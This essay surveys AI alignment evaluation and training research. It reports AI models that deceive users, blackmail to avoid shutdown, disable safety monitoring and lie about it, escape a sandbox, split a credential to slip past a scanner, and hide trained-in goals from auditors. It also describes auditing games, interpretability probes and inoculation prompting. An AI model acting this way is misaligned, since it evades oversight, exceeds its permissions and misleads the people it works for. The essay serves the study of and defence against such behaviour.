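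A developer who had lowered the scores, assuming the models did better because they were being tested, would therefore have made them less accurate. The scores were still useful for ranking, since models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. The word comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by choosing a move using knowledge the character does not have. The model's guesses about grading or oversight may be wrong, as they were in many of the attempts Hsu and Arnesen studied.

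Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's o3 through a part of its training that aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment tasks. During this training, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader metagaming, which includes thinking about how a task will be graded, also increased on tests of engineering ability. Such thinking helps a model score well on almost anything, so training for high scores may encourage it in general.

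One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's results shows how hard an improvement can be to interpret. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, it misbehaved in 95.2% of cases at the end of capabilities training and in 0.7% by the time of release. Metagaming in the same scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learnt to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learnt not to write down its reasoning about the grader. They were still working on a way to distinguish these two explanations.

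How often a model mentions grading is also weak evidence of how it acts on that thought. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), metagaming rose across successive versions of o3, but those versions rarely recognised a test of their preferences and then chose against the grader described in the prompt. GPT-5.5 did this markedly more often, though only when the description of the grader appeared in the user's message, and it metagamed no more than the late version of o3.

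### How much a clean record can rule out

Leike reports that one family of failures has been at essentially zero in Anthropic's models since Sonnet 4.5. A model that shows no failures in testing may still fail in use, but statistics can put an upper limit on the failure rate.

Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate p, and n independent trials produce no failures. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

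p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 10,000 clean trials, the model could still fail about 300 times in a million uses.

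Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports on a simulation that OpenAI ran with coding tasks from its own employees. In about 1 task in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. The last column of the table shows how easily a test could miss a problem this rare.

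| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | practically zero |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | practically zero |

A limit of 300 in a million may be good enough for ordinary mistakes, but it gives little assurance about an action that would be disastrous even once, particularly if the model handles millions of tasks.

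Even this limit holds only if the trials are independent and the judge detects every failure. Ten thousand small variations on twenty scenarios may provide little more evidence than twenty trials, which would raise the limit to about 14%. If the judge detects only 60% of failures, 10,000 apparently clean trials put the limit at 500 failures per million uses rather than 300.

The most important assumption is that the model fails as often in use as it does in tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises 83.7% of tests, the highest rate in Hsu and Arnesen's study. Only 1,630 of the 10,000 clean trials then provide evidence about real use, and the limit rises to about 1,800 failures in a million. The true recognition rate could be higher, because some models may recognise a test without mentioning it.

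If the model recognises every test, the results set no limit on its failure rate in real use. It would produce a clean record whether it failed in one real case in a million or in every one, and more trials of the same kind would not distinguish the two. Models with these two failure rates are equivalent in Santos-Grueiro's sense.

Counting real uses instead of tests only partly solves the problem, because the model may behave well only when it expects someone to check. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works with sensitive data and concludes that nobody is probably keeping logs. A clean record from monitored use would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in that situation.

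### Why behaviour does not identify a goal

Even if none of these problems arose, and developers had a complete and accurate record of everything a model had done, more than one goal would fit that record. *The Alignment Auditor*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes this ambiguity precisely and tries to reduce it.

The method starts with pairs of texts. For each prompt, one text (o⁺) comes from a model after alignment training and the other (o⁻) from the same model before it. The auditor assumes that the trained model's objective gives any text o a score of θ·φ(o). Here φ(o) is a list of numbers describing the text's features, and θ is a list of weights for how much the objective values each feature. The probability that the objective favours o⁺ over o⁻ is:

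P(o⁺ over o⁻) = σ(α θ·Δφ), where Δφ = φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant. The weights affect this probability only through the product θ·Δφ. If v is any list of weights for which v·Δφ = 0 in every pair, the objectives θ and θ + v assign the same probability to everything in the data, so the data provide no evidence for one over the other.

Suppose the trained model's texts are always more polite and shorter than the originals, and the gain in politeness is always proportional to the reduction in length. An objective that rewards politeness would explain the data exactly as well as one that rewards brevity, but the two would score a long, polite answer differently.

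*The Alignment Auditor* narrows the range of plausible objectives over five rounds of data. To test the result, the researchers trained the original model on the inferred objective. In their main experiment, the real objective was to avoid toxic language. With the first round's estimate, the model learnt to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, going off topic or stopping abruptly. With later estimates, it reduced toxicity about as well as a model trained on the real objective. An inferred goal can therefore fit the existing data and still be wrong in ways that show only when a model pursues it hard.

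The method also estimates its own uncertainty, and this estimate correlated strongly (0.989) with a text's distance from the data. The estimate is useful to check before relying on the inferred goal in an unfamiliar case, but it does not show what the model would do there.

These were easy conditions for an audit. The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and wrote passages of about twenty tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers could also check their answers because they had chosen the training objective. Someone auditing a commercial model cannot do this, since the model may not have learnt the objective its developer rewarded. The method also assumes that an objective is a weighted sum of features, which may be too simple for complicated behaviour. When the researchers switched from toxicity to helpfulness, a less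 clear-cut aim, the inferred objective picked the preferred text in about 73% of pairs, and using a larger model barely improved this.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can often make a good decision without knowing a model's goal. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it found in internal testing. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that the model showed more deception than its predecessors. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not always honest with users about what it had done. It would also proceed with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the model as one the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

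In this case a test result changed an important decision, which a check has to do to be worth running. Behavioural tests are good at finding flaws like these, which occurred often enough to show up in a comparison with the previous model and which GPT-6.1 Astra evidently did not hide from the testers. A model that had the goal of being released, and understood what the tests were for, would have had a strong reason to score well. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that tests can catch open misbehaviour, but very little evidence about whether they would catch a model that was concealing its goals.

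Tests that are too short or too unlike real work can also miss misbehaviour that a model does not try to conceal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and that, during limited use inside the company, did things the existing tests had not revealed. Once, it was supposed to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. Another time, it split an access credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and told the user in its comments that it was getting around the scanner.

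OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these incidents, and changed the model's training and safeguards. When the company replayed some of the situations, the revised safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases it judged minor. Better tests can fix this sort of gap, but usually only after someone has seen the failure.

Tests built from known incidents can also make a model look better behaved than it is. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that in a test imitating the conditions of the break-in, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra, the company's next flagship model. In more realistic work environments, the rate fell only by a factor of two or three.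 Training may have fixed the problem mainly in situations like the original one, or Astra may have recognised the imitation.

GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September. On 6 October, according to Engadget, a GPT-6 Astra agent migrating a program inside OpenAI removed the company's monitoring system and then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI already had test results and a record of what its agents had done, but it still had to investigate whether this and a similar incident meant that the agents had a "propensity to evade misalignment monitoring", which is a question about their disposition.

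The test results for OpenAI's next models were no easier to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card from November 2026, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone cannot show whether he is right, because a less aligned model that was better at recognising tests could also have earned them.

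## What auditing games and model internals add

Nobody can check Mowshowitz's reading of the GPT-6.2 Astra scores, because nobody knows that model's real disposition. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model with a flaw they know about and asking other people to find it. They call this an auditing game, and the deliberately flawed model a model organism. These games can show how often an auditing method succeeds, which had to be assumed in the earlier calculation. They also allow a fair test of methods that examine a model's internals instead of only its behavior.

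### A model with a known secret

Marks and colleagues built their model organism from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Chatbots like Claude learn partly from a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's answers by predicting how people would rate them. A reward model makes mistakes, and a chatbot that understood those mistakes could exploit them.

The training had three parts:

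1. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even an omelette. They trained Claude on generated documents, written to look like blog posts and academic papers, that presented these errors as established fact.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and held back the other five.
3. Claude turned out to be quite willing to admit that it wanted a high score. They therefore trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

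The finished model exploited the five errors the researchers had held back, and new ones they introduced only during testing. Only the model's belief that reward models score these behaviours highly connects them, so the researchers could be fairly confident about why it took up behaviours that nobody had rewarded. Auditors of an ordinary model rarely have evidence this clear, because they did not choose what the model would learn.

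### The blind auditing game

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had a sample of the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. The fourth could only send it prompts and read its answers. After a period of open investigation, the organisers gave every team one of the 52 behaviours and asked why the model did it and what else it did for the same reason. Only the three teams with fuller access answered correctly.

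Auditors who talked to the model found many oddities but no explanation for them. When they asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it gave a vague answer about chocolate adding depth of flavour. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. Some auditors wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, as a private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued by mentioning reward models.

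The most successful team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active parts until they found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. That part led the researcher to the documents from the first stage of training. All three successful teams found those documents and could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it.

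Marks and colleagues were astonished at first, because the tool seemed to have extracted a secret from the model. They then found the documents just as well without using the model's internals, by searching the training data for passages similar in meaning to the same sentence. The internals did help in other cases. A search based on the chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes, but some of the parts of the model that are active while it writes that recipe relate to reward-model errors. By switching these parts on and off, the researchers could show that they caused the model to add chocolate.

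The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure alone cannot show which mattered more. The other teams' methods suggest it was mainly the data. Marks and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and they do not expect every real flaw to come from a small set of documents. A company that rents a commercial model, as the engineers with the cluster software might, has neither the weights nor the data, like the fourth team.

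### The public replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, and released it with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Like the original, the new model exploited errors that its training had left out. Its concealment training was more thorough than the original's. An AI interrogator tried many ways of extracting a confession, and the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that gave nothing away. Its confession rate then fell almost to zero, even when the interrogator knew the secret.

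Two methods that had sometimes revealed the original model's secret now revealed almost nothing, although the concealment training had not covered them. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, on the theory that only its usual character has learnt to conceal the secret. It had worked in 1.2% of attempts on the original model. The other, which had worked in 11.4% of attempts, starts a description of the assistant's strange behaviour and lets the model complete it. A method's success on one model organism may therefore depend on how well that model conceals its secret.

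A more hopeful result came from a sparse autoencoder, which found a feature that was active both when the model exploited an error and when it read the documents describing the errors. The researchers had not run an auditing game, though, and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the answer. The feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text, so an auditor could easily have overlooked it.

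### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

Human auditors cannot play the game again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made it repeatable by using an AI auditor and 56 target models, also based on Llama. The targets have 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

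Each behaviour appears in four models, two trained on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. To teach concealment, one model in each pair was trained on discreet answers, and the other was also trained on confessions marked as bad examples. Before concealment training, the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents on about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that these rates were about 1% and 2% after the stronger kind of concealment training.

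The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a target, uses any additional tool it has, and then makes ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is correct. The table gives its average success rate over all targets, with 16 attempts at each. A "helper" is another model that writes a varied set of prompts for the tool and runs them all.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
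|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, a separate automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper made such a difference because the auditor used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never tried it. Steering towards honesty was harmful because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, so the auditor spent its time on false leads. The auditor also sometimes misread good evidence. Reports on one model clearly described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but the auditor took this for sycophancy and missed the real behaviour.

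How a target had learnt its behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learnt from documents and had weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% on models that had learnt from conversations and had stronger concealment training. In this hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than it. The best tool reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two document-trained groups. If all four groups count equally towards its 58.0% average, it averaged about 31% on the two conversation-trained groups.

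Tools that use a model's internals followed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by between three and four points against the stronger concealment training.

Besides these detection rates, the earlier calculation requires the rate at which audits raise false alarms about clean models. AuditBench does not measure this because every target has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor that must make ten guesses will make ten about a clean model too. On the most favourable assumption, that an audit never raises a false alarm, a pass from one that detects 58.0% of flaws multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 1/(1 − 0.58), or about 2.4. Developers who were 80% confident that the model was safe would then become about 90% confident, but only 84% confident at the hardest group's detection rate of 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues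 say that nobody knows which group future models will most resemble.

### Three ways to read a model's internals

While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. Three of their methods range from checking for one chosen concept to describing the activations in ordinary English.

**Linear probes.** Astral Codex Ten, a blog, explains these with an imaginary model that has three neurons. A researcher has the model process many texts about cats and averages the activations, which gives, say, w = (0.8, 0, 0.35). This list defines a direction. The probe then measures how closely any new activation h points the same way:

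score = (h · w) / (|h| |w|)

An activation of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.99, so the model is probably processing something about cats. An activation of (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.14. Activations in real models contain thousands of numbers, but the procedure is the same.

Anthropic built a probe for the concept of being in a test and used it on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the system card, the probe indicated test awareness between 8% and 17% of the time. A developer can use a figure like this to judge how far to trust a good test score. The method requires researchers to know what they are looking for, and a probe's quality depends on the examples used to build it. A model might represent cats as pets and cats in biology along different internal directions, and a probe for one could miss the other. Using a probe's readings in training can also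 lead a model to represent the concept some other way.

**Sparse autoencoders.** With these, researchers do not have to choose a concept in advance. They train a small network to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary that it learns as it goes:

h ≈ a<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>3</sub>d<sub>3</sub> + …

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and nearly all the a's are zero for any one activation. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages on which it is most active. They can then turn it up or down to see whether the model's behaviour changes, as Marks and colleagues did with the omelette.

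In AuditBench, a sparse autoencoder helped the auditor investigate a model that argued against AI regulation. The auditor found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. With the autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about policy, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16. This was one of the autoencoder's better results, but text completion with a helper, which needs no access to the model's internals, succeeded in 15 of 16.

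**Natural language autoencoders.** Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to translate activations into English. They started with two copies of the model under study. The first, V, receives an activation h and writes a short text. The second, R, sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average of

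|h − R(V(h))|²

so V learns to write whatever helps R most. Nothing in this formula rewards a text for being true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, because in some early experiments without this step the texts had degenerated into gibberish. The finished systems recovered between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations.

One experiment suggests that text translations of a model's activations can reflect information the model uses. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the translation. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations.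 The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test on the original Claude model from the 2025 game, this time with an AI auditor that had no training data. The auditor found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool, and in under 3% without it. This is an advance on 2025, when the successful teams had relied on finding the right documents. The rate is still low, and the researchers had adjusted the grading to give more credit for evidence from internals, which they thought an earlier rubric had undervalued. The results also depended on the layer, or stage of processing, from which they took the activations. Translations from a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not reward models.

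The translations also contain made-up details. One described a text as naming a particular Korean chronicle when the text was only about Korean historical records in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check against the text itself. There is no such reference for claims about what the model was thinking.

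### Whether auditing should have a score

AuditBench puts into practice much of what Marks (2025), one of its authors, had proposed about seven months earlier. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* argued that researchers should build tools that raise an auditing agent's success rate on standard test models. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* had already shown how to measure this, by giving an agent a tool and checking whether it succeeds more often over many attempts.

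Marks contrasted alignment with fields like performance optimisation, where researchers agree on what counts as an improvement. In alignment, he wrote, people mostly learn whether a project worked from how others receive the paper. He added that newcomers don't know what to work on and that a few prominent people end up setting the direction. He accepted that the score would mean little until there were many more good test models, which take a lot of work to make. He estimated that the first took 8 to 12 months of full-time work for one person, though he thought he could make another in 1.5 to 3 months.

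The researcher Richard Ngo disagreed strongly in the comments. He argued that great advances come from new ways of understanding a subject, which nobody can score in advance. Predicting which problems in biology Darwin's theory could solve would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. He wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else. He thought a bad measure was worse than none because it misleads people.

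Marks agreed with Ngo about bad measures but replied that he was defending one particular measure. He also thought that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as physicists did with the atomic bomb in 1945. He complained, fairly, that Ngo had not explained what was wrong with auditing games specifically.

In the discussion, Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would differ too much from the dangerous ones. Simple questioning works well on current models because they are bad at keeping secrets, but he did not expect it to work on the systems he feared most. Fabien Roger thought that building good test models was most of the work. He expected a given method to succeed almost always on one model and almost never on another, in which case a small rise in the average success rate would mean little.

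AuditBench later supported much of this. The tool with the best average score did very well on document-trained models but helped little on the hardest group. A researcher aiming only to raise the average could keep improving results on the easier models while learning almost nothing about the others. But Sheshadri and colleagues exposed this weakness by testing every tool on all four groups. Standard test models are a good way to check whether a claimed advance is real, as long as nobody treats the average as the goal.

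### The case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a major breakthrough (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). He used to accept an appealing argument for studying internals, that a deceptive AI can say whatever its developers want to hear but should find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. In 2025 he came to think that this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either.

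His reasons include errors in the tools and the lack of a ground truth to check their results against. Proving that something is absent is harder still, because researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. It is unclear whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to be sure. One commenter suggested that if people ever understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny pieces of a model that researchers try to explain.

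Nanda is not very confident in this forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might discover something better. He still wants the field to pursue interpretability as one of several imperfect checks, because he thinks it can contribute a "de-correlated signal", meaning evidence that may hold up when the other checks fail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes, which he finds simple and boring but effective. By December 2025 his team had given up trying to understand models completely, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argued for testing interpretability work on measurable tasks connected to safety.

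Even a weak signal can be useful if it is independent of the other evidence. Say the developers whose model passed a behavioural audit are 90% confident that it is safe, which is odds of 9:1. They then use a probe that flags 30% of the unsafe models that pass the audit and 10% of the safe ones (both figures are illustrative). A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and raises their confidence to 92%. A flag divides the odds by three and lowers their confidence to 75%, which would justify a closer look. Neither result gives nearly as much assurance as Nanda's critics had hoped for, but this is enough to support his more modest claim.

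It is still unclear how independent the evidence from model internals is. In the 2025 game, the winning search through the model's features led to the same documents as an ordinary text search, so the two together were hardly stronger evidence than either alone. The omelette experiment did add separate evidence, because it connected the documents to something the model did. A commenter on Nanda's essay also suggested that in commercial products, a model's internals may be less misleading than its answers, because companies put great effort into making the answers sound friendly and much less into shaping the internal activity.

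### From implanted flaws to natural ones

All the success rates above come from flaws that researchers planted, and the auditors knew there was something to find. Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find. The original Claude model was trained on many documents describing its hidden flaw, and even with an empty prompt it mentioned reward-model errors in 2.4% of its outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind alters a small, readable part of a model's activity. A flaw that developed gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely.

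However, an auditor could find many natural flaws more easily than the behaviours in AuditBench's hardest group. The researchers trained their models hard to keep secrets, while a flaw that arises by accident may come with no tendency to hide it. A model that learns both a bad goal and a reason to conceal it would be difficult to audit, but no one has a confirmed natural example on which to measure an auditor's success.

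Internals have already helped explain milder, naturally occurring flaws. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw in the translated activations a fixation on the user really being a Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. They guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data. Independent confirmation of this kind is about as good as evidence gets when the cause of a flaw isn't known in advance.

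Evaluation awareness is harder to confirm, because nobody can observe what a model believes about its situation. Anthropic found signs of it in the translations for 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being tested there. The figure was 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made test prompts more realistic, which tended to lower the measured rate, and adjusted the model's internal sense of being tested, which moved the rate up or down as expected. They conclude that the measure tracks real awareness, but not that a rate of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time. On one blackmail test, the measure showed less awareness than the model openly expressed.

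Checks like these can show that a finding is genuine, but not how many flaws an audit missed, and a clean result means little if audits miss many flaws. Marks suggests auditing models that are already on the market and comparing the results with the problems users found. For example, auditors could test whether their methods would have found the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. This would be a more realistic test than any model organism provides, but it would cover only flaws that somebody had noticed. It would leave out any goals that a model had successfully hidden from its users.

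## What training methods have achieved

The main attraction of shaping is that better training could prevent some of these hidden goals from forming, which would make the model safer to use whether or not anyone had checked it.

Progress since 2025 has surprised some alignment researchers. Early that year, Leike was nervous enough about the latest models to write an internal Anthropic memo about them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with test cases, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. In *Alignment is not solved*, he admits that the memo aged badly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure,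 because models improve gradually and no single model will gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, Carlsmith's worry about having no room for mistakes is much less pressing.

### Training away blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic showed that models from across the industry sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which it called agentic misalignment. Leike writes that Anthropic fixed this in its own models with simple measures: some example responses for the model to imitate, prompts for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of this behaviour in tests has been essentially zero. He adds that training a malicious version of Claude would be about as easy.

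Anthropic described the underlying experiments in May 2026. Its researchers concluded that the main cause of the blackmail was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat without software tools. Faced with an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in stories tend to act. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The researchers had also considered whether training was accidentally rewarding blackmail, or whether the behavior had spread from capabilities training.

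To fill the gap, the researchers first generated thousands of scenarios like those in the test and trained Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, using temporary instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

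| What Sonnet 4 trained on | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Responses that resist temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Responses that also give ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of responses with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last of these datasets, the person has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Although this is quite unlike the test, the dataset worked as well as one 28 times its size. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

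Some of the released models' low scores are more trustworthy than others. Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic considers this kind of training risky because it removes the behavior that testers look for and may leave the broader problem in place. Opus 4.5 reached zero without it, so its score is better evidence of a general improvement.

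### Reasons, documents and character

The success of the advice data suggested that the model had learnt some ethical reasoning along with the correct answers, so Anthropic's researchers tried teaching it the constitution directly. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was written with the blackmail test in mind. The researchers chose documents over chat because a model learns most of its facts from documents, and training it to assert new facts in conversation may teach it that the assistant is a character who makes things up.

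The improvement lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, which were the tasks most likely to help anyway. Anthropic does not claim that its methods would prevent reward hacking in a model whose training tasks reward it. The models also seem not to have fully adopted the new character. After training on the constitution, they answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and Opus 4.5 still did so.

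Character training can also aim at a trait that limits the damage if other training fails. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution for a model that dislikes risking its resources. They chose constant risk aversion, meaning that the model's willingness to take a gamble does not depend on how much it already has. A misaligned model with this trait should prefer a safe deal with people to a risky rebellion. The character-trained models did about as well as models trained directly on the test format, which they had never seen. On unfamiliar kinds of problem, character training worked better than direct training for two of the four models studied.

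Such a trait could reduce the harm from a bad goal that every audit had missed, which is one of the better arguments for shaping. It helps only if it persists in a model whose other training has gone wrong, and Dhoot and colleagues' results do not establish that.

Some results on character training are less encouraging. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested character-trained models for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated areas. No model did anything egregious, but after reinforcement learning based on a constitution, 15.0% to 40.5% of answers showed subtler misalignment, depending on how the researchers wrote the rules. The rate for gpt-oss-20b, the comparison model, was 1.0%. The higher figures include answers that the judge tagged as politically sensitive, so they probably overstate the problem. In another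 test, two of the character-trained models sent confidential documents to an outside address in response to prompts that gpt-oss-20b declined.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes developers have to train on data that they know contains bad behaviour, because they cannot find and remove all of it. Inoculation prompting changes the lesson that a model draws from such data. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the procedure for coding problems whose recorded solutions cheat:

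1. Each training example pairs a request x with a response y. Here, x asks for a working program, and y is a program that passes the visible test by hard-coding its answer.
2. The developers add an instruction to x that asks for the cheating openly, for example by saying that the code should fail on all other inputs. They leave y as it is.
3. They train the model on the altered pairs.
4. When people use the model, the instruction is absent.

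Wichers and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming data in which every solution cheated, but they added an instruction to the prompts asking for the cheating. This teaches the model to cheat when asked to, which is much less harmful than cheating when someone asks for a working program. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. It had evidently learned some useful skills from the examples, such as following instructions and writing valid code, without adopting the cheating.

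Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrated the effect with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the model always speaks Spanish, it learnt to use capitals but went on answering in English. They argue that training changes a model most where the data differ from what it already predicts, so if the prompt accounts for the Spanish, training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. They also found that a single sentence describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three datasets.

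The wording of an instruction can matter a lot. When Wichers and colleagues tried to prevent sycophancy, telling the model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

A more serious limitation is that the unwanted behaviour may remain. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, confirmed that inoculated models look well behaved on standard tests, but the misalignment returned when the researchers added cues that resembled the training data. These cues included the original instruction and harmless instructions of a similar form, some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, but it did not disappear.

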